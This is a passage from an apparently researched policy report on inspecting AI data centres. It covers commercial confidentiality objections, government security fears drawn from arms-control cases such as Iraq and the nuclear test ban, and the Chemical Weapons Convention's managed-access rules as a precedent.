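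Sharing a building gives tenants some privacy, because a total for many customers reveals little about any one of them. If a building has only one tenant, its total describes that tenant exactly. Large cloud companies seem aware of this. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, reported that several had refused to supply figures for an EU energy database and had told their landlords not to report any building where they were the only tenant. An AI inspection usually removes the privacy of a shared total, because the inspector needs separate figures for each block of chips.

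### Microsoft's review of a military customer

In 2025 Microsoft investigated Israel's defence ministry, a customer of its Azure cloud service, without opening the ministry's files. Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) reported in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Azure's terms, or that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did with other cloud providers.

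On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), The Guardian also reported that the unit had a segregated area in Azure, and that leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands. Microsoft's published statements do not confirm either detail.

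Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, along with technical consultants, for a second review. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers could use the company's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that neither the company, the law firm nor any technical contractor ever opened the ministry's content.

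These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. They were enough for Microsoft to disable certain subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, though it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate. But the reviewers did not examine the stored files, so they could not establish from them what the ministry had kept. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its promises to customers. The company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation, and he cited no technical barrier to doing so.

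An AI inspector limited to business records would probably be in a similar position. The records might show that a tenant had rented 3,000 accelerators for six months, but not whether it had used them to train a model or simulate the climate. A suspected tenant might also leave before anyone could check further. The IDF unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to the Guardian report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

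*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026. The company is introducing stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts and reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. It had already opened a new channel for staff to report concerns, anonymously if they wish. None of these measures involves looking at customers' data. Microsoft evidently prefers to learn more about customers before taking them on, and to rely on its own staff to report problems.

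### Secrecy about water and electricity

Operators also guard facts that reveal far less than a job log would. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington sent public-records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre and found that 25 of 31 had signed at least one non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with a data-centre company, according to the university's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reported that the agreements often cover the project's size and its energy and water needs, and sometimes the company's name.

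A Virginia water authority blacked out a data centre's expected water use in a contract, and a local news outlet took the authority to court. WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) reports that officials called the figure proprietary and cited an NDA. Their claim makes some sense, because a rival could roughly estimate the amount of computing from the amount of cooling water.

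Companies and officials who sign NDAs say the agreements protect corporate secrets and let both sides negotiate freely, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). But in March 2026 Microsoft became the first major technology company to announce that it would stop using NDAs with local governments where it builds data centres, Bisnow reported. This suggests that some of the secrecy is habit, which companies can drop when it becomes unpopular. NDAs are also weak evidence of what operators would lose from an inspection, because a company may want to keep a figure from the public and its competitors but be willing to show it to an inspector in confidence.

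The EU's energy rules offer a better test, because operators report to officials who must keep the figures confidential. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres with computing equipment rated at 500 kilowatts or more. Each year, operators must report facts such as floor area, energy use and the level of backup in their power and cooling systems. Article 5(5) classes the figures for individual sites as commercially sensitive, so the public sees only national and EU totals.

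The industry largely wrote that protection itself. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed identical confidentiality clauses, and that the Commission adopted the text almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Sources close to the Commission said officials feared that operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. Even with the clause in place, only 36 per cent of eligible sites had reported.

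The poor response was due partly to secrecy, but Dietrich also describes unclear definitions and governments that had not set up the reporting system. Still, operators had some reason to doubt the promise of confidentiality, because the Netherlands had published its operators' submitted forms. One landlord told Dietrich that several large cloud companies and other business tenants had refused contract clauses obliging them to supply data. The landlord has a legal duty to report but needs its tenants' data to do so. An operator facing an AI inspection could easily be in the same position.

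The Commission may loosen this secrecy a little, though most of what operators report would stay secret. In September 2026 it proposed a public rating scheme for individual data centres, with the first labels expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* explains that the draft would exempt the figures on the label from the confidentiality clause.

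### Why some operators might want to be checked

Customers already want outside evidence that an operator keeps its promises. Amazon's service terms for its Nitro system, for example, guarantee that Amazon staff have no access to customers' work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such guarantees are hard for outsiders to check, and that a third party verified the controls in this case. Amazon evidently thought it worthwhile to let an outsider examine part of its security.

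Onni Aarne, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks operators could go much further. Some chips can already produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies them and the software they are running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending this to whole data centres and adding tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters. An operator could then prove a claim about, for example, a model's general design without revealing its weights. Aarne expects commercial benefits: customers would trust the operator more, AI companies could show regulators at any moment that they met security requirements, and they could run their models abroad more safely.

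This is a good reply to operators who say that any outside check will drive customers away, but a less convincing reason for them to welcome AI inspections. Customers pay for proof that nobody can see their work, while an inspector wants to know what the work is. Attestation could satisfy both if the tenant runs a known, approved program. If the tenant runs its own secret software, it would still have to let someone examine it, or the signed statement would mean little to the inspector. A bank also has little obvious reason to pay extra for proof that another tenant has not trained too large a model. Aarne acknowledges that parts of the technology still need research, and that regulators cannot require it without precise standards.

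### Which objections better terms could meet

Most of the commercial objections concern the terms of an inspection. An operator that won't publish its chip count might disclose it to an inspector who reports only whether it matches the declaration. An operator that refuses a probe beside the chips might accept a slow meter on the power supply. The cloud companies' refusal to report energy data also seems to be partly about terms, since Dietrich links it to their doubts about confidentiality. Dietrich proposes that tenants report their computing capacity directly to the authorities under anonymous identifiers, so they would not have to give the figures to their landlords.

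Letting the inspector leave with only a yes-or-no answer would address some objections but not others. A drug company worried about its research plans would have little left to fear, provided it trusted the inspector or the equipment. But a tenant that keeps its presence in the building secret could still object to anyone asking about its racks, and a cloud company that has promised its customers that nobody can observe their work would have to break or change that promise.

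An operator could write inspection rights into new contracts, but large customers can refuse the clause, as some did over energy data, and might threaten to rent elsewhere. They would have less power to refuse if inspection rules covered every operator they could turn to. If the rules applied in only one country, some customers could move their work abroad, where the inspector could no longer see it.

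## Why do governments resist inspection of machines that also do state work?

Governments resist these inspections mainly because the access needed to verify that they are following a rule can also reveal their weaknesses to a rival. A company mostly risks losing money, so better terms can resolve many of its objections. A government also has to consider what the inspecting state would do with the information in a war, when promises of confidentiality would offer little protection. Political scientists studied this problem in arms control long before anyone proposed inspecting AI computing, and much of their reasoning applies to data centres.

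### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Two rivals could in principle negotiate the balance of power that an arms race would produce, without spending money on the weapons. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a state could end its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and explains why states refuse to do so.

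A state tempted to cheat on an agreement will comply only if cheating would probably turn out badly for it, so its rival needs some minimum chance of detecting a violation. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. The chance can be below 100 per cent, because a state that benefits from the agreement would lose those benefits if caught.

A rival can sometimes learn enough to verify an agreement from outside, with satellites and spies. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections because nobody could hide a battleship under construction. When outside observation isn't enough, the host has to let inspectors in, and they may see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. If they learn enough, their government may gain more by attacking, or by arming to exploit the weaknesses they found, than by keeping the agreement. The host can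 foresee this, so it will refuse any access beyond a certain maximum, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement.

An agreement is possible only if the rival needs no more access than the host can safely give. Otherwise both sides miss a deal that would have made them better off. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm and inspect each other.

They express the first requirement as an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, an agreement can keep the host from cheating only if

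δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is how much more the agreement is worth to the two sides combined than its collapse. G is how much better off the host would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is what it costs to try to build the weapon for one period. λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within that period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. δ, a number below 1, appears on both sides because future gains count for slightly less than present ones. The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the largest reward the host could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

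The faster cheating can succeed, the more closely the rival has to watch, and cheating with computers can be quick. The classified block in the imaginary facility could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 19 days, so an annual visit could easily miss the whole run. Inspectors would need nearly continuous readings, which reveal more than a yearly visit does.

The model also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. Coe and Vaynman note that agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms increase, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. The training classifiers tested so far would raise hundreds of false alarms at a busy site, so this assumption fits a shared data centre poorly.

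How much an inspection harms the host country depends on what other secrets are kept at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a country where private firms own the relevant sites and a free press reports on public affairs with one where the army owns the sites and the government controls the press. The second country would reveal much more by admitting the same inspectors. American companies' AI data centres mostly resemble the first case, but the US Army's plan to put commercial data centres on its bases would make some of them more like the second.

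A government may resist inspection to hide a weakness rather than a violation. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of some war material had become dangerously low. Ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A defence ministry whose classified accelerators were old or mostly idle could have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

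### A bargain in invented numbers

Suppose two states are considering a limit on large training runs. Compared with complying, a state gains 20 units if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings no expected gain when 20 × (1 − p) is no more than 30 × p, that is, when p is at least 40 per cent.

| Method | Chance of detection | Expected gain from cheating | Security cost to the host | What remains of the 10 |
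|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 20% | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Intermediate method | 45% | −2.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Reading job logs | 60% | −10 | 15 | −5 |

Both states could accept chip counting, but it would not deter either from cheating. Reading the logs would deter cheating, but it would make each state reveal more than the agreement was worth. Only the intermediate method works, which might consist of a power meter on each block of chips and a right to ask about unexplained readings.

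Small changes can rule out even the intermediate method. If the gain from cheating were 30 instead of 20, the chance of detection would have to reach 50 per cent, and only the method that neither side could accept would achieve that. Adding a classified block to the building could raise the host's loss under the intermediate method from 8 to 11, and the host would then refuse the inspection even though it could pass.

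Governments could accept weaker inspections if they had a credible way to punish violations more heavily. If a cheat lost 80 when caught, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and inspectors could just count chips. But it is hard to see who would impose a penalty that large on a great power.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the security risk of an inspection comes from what the other side might do with the information, so it depends on who is inspecting. The example treats that risk as fixed, but a government might show an ally the same logs at very little risk.

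### Where shared computing falls

Some technologies have been much easier to control by treaty than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains part of the difference with two variables. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology and how cheaply it spreads. More inspection is needed when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection reveals more sensitive information when the technology is highly integrated.

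| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

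Limits on space weapons became harder to agree on during the Cold War, as satellites became more widely used and harder to tell apart from weapons. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could distinguish a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon fairly easily. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks about banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections for such a ban could reveal so much about American systems that the risk would be unacceptable.

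Shared computing seems to fall clearly in the dead zone. A defence ministry and a drug company can use identical accelerators, and switching one from civilian to military work may require only a new job or, as with the Venado supercomputer, a new network. Banks, weather forecasters and weapons designers also use the same kind of chip, so integration is very high.

However, applying Vaynman and Volpe's theory to computer chips goes beyond their evidence. They left out components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons by themselves. They expected most of the excluded technologies to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but also noted that states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of treaties on computer chips is therefore weak evidence that such treaties are impossible.

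Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because telling a military AI system from a civilian one would require access to its inner workings. This seems too pessimistic for some rules. If a limit covered every training run above a certain size, military or civilian, inspectors would only have to tell large training runs from other work, which current classifiers can often do. If military runs were exempt, inspectors would again have to tell military from civilian runs, because a government could call any suspicious run military.

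Inspectors can enter a nuclear power station without learning much about the host's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. A data centre that ran only declared AI training might be similarly easy to open to inspectors, but one that also ran a military intelligence system would not be, unless the inspectors agreed to stay out of that part.

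Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could restrict how a technology is used rather than who has it. States could, for example, ban certain AI-directed attacks without inspecting any computers. But a state would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

### Three inspections or seven

In talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union got stuck on how many inspections to allow (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven. More visits would give more assurance but also more opportunities for spying.

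The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty as well as the numbers. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year avoided the need for intrusive inspections by allowing underground tests to continue. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

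How well a quota of visits would deter secret tests still depended on technical facts. Suppose a country had 100 suspicious tremors in a year, one of which was a secret test. Three randomly chosen visits would find it 3 per cent of the time and seven would find it 7 per cent of the time, so neither quota would deter much. If better instruments cut the suspicious tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. At the 40 per cent threshold from the earlier example, the treaty would then work with seven visits but not with three.

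Negotiators of a data-centre agreement could face the same argument. In the earlier example of a busy site, only about 10 of the classifier's 316 alarms were real. If inspectors chose alarms at random, three visits would give them about a 9 per cent chance of finding a real violation, and seven visits about 20 per cent. Reducing false alarms would probably help such an agreement more than negotiating a few extra visits.

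### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. At the same time, the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow President Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

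In Iraq, the places that mattered most to weapons inspectors also protected Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he also lived in them. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and running his personal security, so interviews with its staff could have revealed information useful to assassins as well as inspectors. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings of meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

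Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Senior American officials had taken its obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding something. Their suspicion was understandable, because Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But Iraq had reason to refuse inspections whether or not it had weapons, so its refusals were weak evidence that it had any.

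Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. That is hard to establish for a war with several causes. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that fear of spying explains a good deal of Iraq's behaviour.

The case also weakens the argument for a neutral body that reports only whether the host complied. UNSCOM belonged to the United Nations, and an interested government still infiltrated it. An international agency for AI would have the same problem, since few people can inspect a large computing cluster and many of them would come from the countries with the most to gain from spying. Even if the agency were impartial, a host would probably insist on controlling what inspectors could see, as in managed access.

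### Data centres as targets

In early March 2026, Iran began attacking commercial data centres in retaliation for the American and Israeli military campaign against it. According to Amazon's account, quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another strike landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

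The sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of the three zones of its Emirates region. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported a further cruise missile attack in July, but its source is a statement by Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

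There is no sign that Iran needed an inspector's help to find the data centres it attacked. A large data centre is visible from space, so hiding its location is a weak reason to refuse an inspection. An attacker would find details of the inside more useful. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can keep running, but in Bahrain the damage spread across more zones than this design could withstand. An attacker who knew which buildings backed each other up, or where the power came in, could try to cause such a failure on purpose. Inspectors might learn these things by tracing the network cables.

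An inspection could also reveal which hall runs the military's work. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a rival could use inspection records to plan strikes on civilian factories that might produce weapons in wartime, or to sabotage them in peacetime. In a shared data centre, civilian tenants would be at risk too, so a bank whose servers stood next to a military system would have good reason not to want anyone to confirm it.

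Fear that inspections would help an enemy choose targets may have shaped the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that easy access to the bases could have given the United States valuable targeting information. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that the United States and Israel have since tried to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities. Other governments will probably remember those attacks when asked to open their computing sites to inspectors, though the attacks don't show that inspection data guided any strike.

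### Whether better analysis would help

Better instruments sometimes make an agreement possible. American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit improved spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the fact that military and civilian rockets had become easier to tell apart, because missiles had moved into underground silos while civilian rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads.

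The disagreement matters for computing. If better sensors made the difference, progress in reading power use and network traffic is encouraging. If the technology itself had to change, the outlook is worse, because the hardware for AI and scientific simulation is growing more alike.

Daley doubts that better analysis will help as much as its supporters hope. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Software that can find a hidden run in the records can also extract other information from them. A series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. The inspecting state could combine even a narrow report with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to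 estimate when the next model was due. It can also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better tools.

Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears such inferences hands over less data, so its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians then demand more access, which makes the first government more fearful. A technically better monitor could therefore make agreement harder.

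The invented bargain shows when Daley would be right. Suppose new software raised the detection rate of chip counting from 20 to 45 per cent. The two states would gain a better option than any they had before if the harm to security rose from 3 to 6, but they would gain nothing if it rose to 11. Daley gives good reasons to expect both detection and harm to rise, but he doesn't measure which would rise faster, and the answer probably differs between instruments. A slow power meter on a whole building records limited information however clever the software is, whereas analysts could keep extracting new secrets from a full set of job logs for years.

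He proposes letting the host check what the monitoring collects, keeps and passes on. He calls this filterability, and says nobody yet knows whether it can work for large AI systems against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to test how much information each monitoring method leaks before they negotiate. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

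### How much of the problem is political

Some nuclear-policy specialists think technical proposals get too much attention. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) grant that limited technology has held back nuclear verification, but argue that the main obstacles have been political, both at home and between states. They expect the same for AI. They also advise against planning verification around the worst case, though they consider this natural when governments face a dangerous technology and know little about what their rivals can do.

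The advice applies to both sides of an inspection. A verifier that insists on catching every evasion will ask for more access than any host could grant, and a host that assumes its rival will extract every secret will refuse even a power meter. In the invented bargain, the two sides lose a workable deal if the verifier demands 60 per cent detection when 40 would be enough, or if the host rates the burden of the intermediate method at 11 when it is really 8.

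The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 partly supports Panda and McKeon's view. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at almost any missile-related site, but later decided it could not accept them itself. A narrower plan, with a sensor that did not reveal the design of permitted missiles, made agreement easier. But the Soviet leadership also changed its mind about what it had to protect. According to Coe and Vaynman, it concluded that the army was resisting inspections mostly to cover up waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues more generally that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible, including agreements with intensive inspections.

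However, Iraq is a serious objection to any advice to set worst cases aside. Saddam's officials feared that spies would use the inspections against him, and spies did. A government deciding whether to open a data centre that its intelligence services use cannot dismiss that risk as far-fetched. Panda and McKeon's advice seems safer for the verifier, which can often tolerate a small undetected violation, than for the host, which may never be able to undo the loss of a secret.

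Governments may also lack political will for reasons unrelated to inspections. Perry World House notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. Daley points out that a country which expects a lasting advantage from being first to build a more powerful AI has little reason to agree to any monitoring. The value of restraint would then be well below 10 for that country, and there would be no agreement for even a harmless inspection to support. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

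A government could estimate what an inspection would reveal, rather than assume the worst, by asking its own intelligence staff what they would learn from a comparable inspection of a rival. The CIA did this for general disarmament in 1951, comparing what each side would gain from inspections. It recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it saw no other way to be sure that the Soviet Union was complying.

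## How did earlier treaties inspect dual-use sites and protect secrets?

Arms-control negotiators have usually dealt with the fear of spying by letting the host limit what inspectors see. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which opened ordinary chemical factories to foreign inspectors, has the most detailed rules for this. Agreements on nuclear material and missiles protected secrets in other ways, and talks on similar rules for biology collapsed in 2001.

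### Routine visits to chemical plants

Many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose. A toxic chemical is legal if its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. Nerve agents such as sarin are in Schedule 1, and phosgene is in Schedule 3. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), member states must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, including some that make unlisted organic chemicals. Inspectors then visit to check the declarations.

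Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were at plants outside all three schedules, so most of the inspections were at businesses with no connection to weapons. This is an encouraging precedent for inspecting data centres that mostly run ordinary work, such as banking software and weather models.

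### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine visits cannot find undeclared factories, so Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council stops it by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

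*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the same US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable, which starts when the inspectors reach the host country's point of entry.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
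| 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary the accuser drew, or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours | The host gives access inside the boundary the accuser drew |

If the host rejects a boundary, the alternative it proposes must enclose all of the original. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's version stands, but the host must also give access inside the original boundary. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours. With the minimum notice, a host can keep inspectors out of an undeclared building for five days. For most declared plants, the limit is about 39 hours.

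Five days is enough time to move evidence, so the inspectors film the exits and can search departing vehicles, again with limits to protect secrets. They cannot search people or their private cars. That concession was reasonable for chemical munitions, which are hard to hide under a coat, but it would be a poor one for AI because a disk holding a large model's weights fits in a pocket.

Evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive, even when the visit is arranged and the country is broadly cooperating. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. It had advised the Syrian authorities to keep them where they were. When the team arrived, Syrian officials said the cylinders were gone. A day later they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard,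 where the team found parts that may have come from them. Syria has promised to investigate. If the missing evidence had been a computing job, the inspectors would have had no such remains to examine.

### What the host may cover

Inside the boundary, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors can see and do, an arrangement called managed access. The host can clear papers from offices, cover equipment and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that the results do not reveal a company's recipe.

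If a site has many sensitive buildings, the host can ask the inspectors to pick a certain number or percentage of them to inspect. Because the inspectors choose, the host can't steer them to the harmless ones. The same method works for the contents of a building. The imaginary facility's 20,000 accelerators would fill about 40 racks if they were packed as densely as El Capitan's. If an undeclared job used three of those racks and the inspectors picked ten at random, they would have a 59 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. That would be a respectable chance of detection if they could recognise the job.

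A host that hides something from inspectors must make "every reasonable effort" to show that it has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host can protect national security, but it cannot use that right to conceal a breach. The inspectors' report must also assess how much access they got, which puts an uncooperative host's refusals on record.

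### Switching off the computers

One of the listed protections is "Logging off of computer systems and turning off of data indicating devices". In a chemical plant, this hides little that inspectors need. The computers hold production recipes and customer lists, while the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, and turning off a screen doesn't change the chemical in a sample.

In a data centre, inspectors come to examine the computers themselves. Logging off might not stop a job, but it would close the screens that list the jobs, and "data indicating devices" could well include power meters and the chips' own counters. If these were turned off too, inspectors would be left with cabinets, cables and fan noise, roughly what reporters saw on their tour of El Capitan.

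If a data centre's host restricted access, it would still have to give inspectors some other proof that its machines were complying with the rules. A chemical company can offer a partial look or a restricted test, but a data centre operator has no accepted equivalent, because inspectors can learn almost nothing about a rack's work by looking at it. The chemical weapons treaty also lets hosts protect only information unrelated to chemical weapons. Nobody can tell whether a computing job is related to the rule being enforced without knowing what the job is, so the host would be deciding the point in dispute.

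A treaty on computing would probably need the opposite provision, a list of readings that the host must leave on. The host could still log off everything else.

### Keeping inspectors quiet

Managed access limits what inspectors see, and separate rules cover what they do with that information. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids inspectors to record information they come across by accident if it has no bearing on compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but the ban on disclosing what they learned has no end date. The host can keep photographs and plans locked up at its own site. Where possible, the OPCW stores information in a form that does not identify the plant.

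Governments get at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about them. No citizen of the accusing state can join a challenge inspection team, but that state can send an observer if the host agrees. The observer can talk to the accusing state's embassy throughout the inspection.

If a secret leaks, the Director-General can punish the employee and, in serious cases, waive the employee's immunity from prosecution. The organisation is not liable, so a drug company whose process has reached a competitor would get little compensation from seeing the inspector punished. The rules also cannot make an expert forget what a well-designed network looked like. They seem adequate for careless or greedy inspectors, but much less so for the kind of infiltration that happened in Iraq.

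### A right that nobody has used

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025. The organisation has instead sent special missions to countries including Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain under other arrangements. The OPCW explains that the Convention's drafters had a different political and security environment in mind.

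The right to request an inspection can deter cheating even though it has not been used, and a government planning a secret factory might well worry about a visit at 12 hours' notice. But a request is also a public accusation, and the accused state can make its own accusation in return. The treaty requires members to name the airport or other point of entry where inspectors should arrive, but 51 of the 193 had not done so, which suggests that many governments don't expect a request soon.

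Inspectors train for challenge inspections every year, but none has ever been carried out. Nobody knows how the negotiated boundary, the covered equipment and the duty to offer other proof would work against a government that was hiding something. People who propose managed access for data centres can therefore cite decades of routine visits in its favour, but no challenge inspections.

### What American law adds

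The United States narrowed its obligations when it wrote the treaty into domestic law. Under the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, the owner of a site can refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. For a routine visit, a judge issues an administrative warrant if the paperwork shows that the plant is subject to inspection. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause that someone has broken the law. A foreign government whose suspicions rest on secret intelligence might be unwilling to give an American judge enough evidence for such a warrant.

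The Act also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and this power is still in the U.S. Code. The treaty has no such exception. It lets a government protect secrets during an inspection, but requires every member to allow inspections. If other countries copied the American law, a state suspected of a violation could refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

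As passed, the Act prohibited sending samples to laboratories abroad. It also excluded research data, pricing, personnel records and several other kinds of information from inspection unless the treaty required them. Congress amended the section containing these limits in 2001, according to the U.S. Code.

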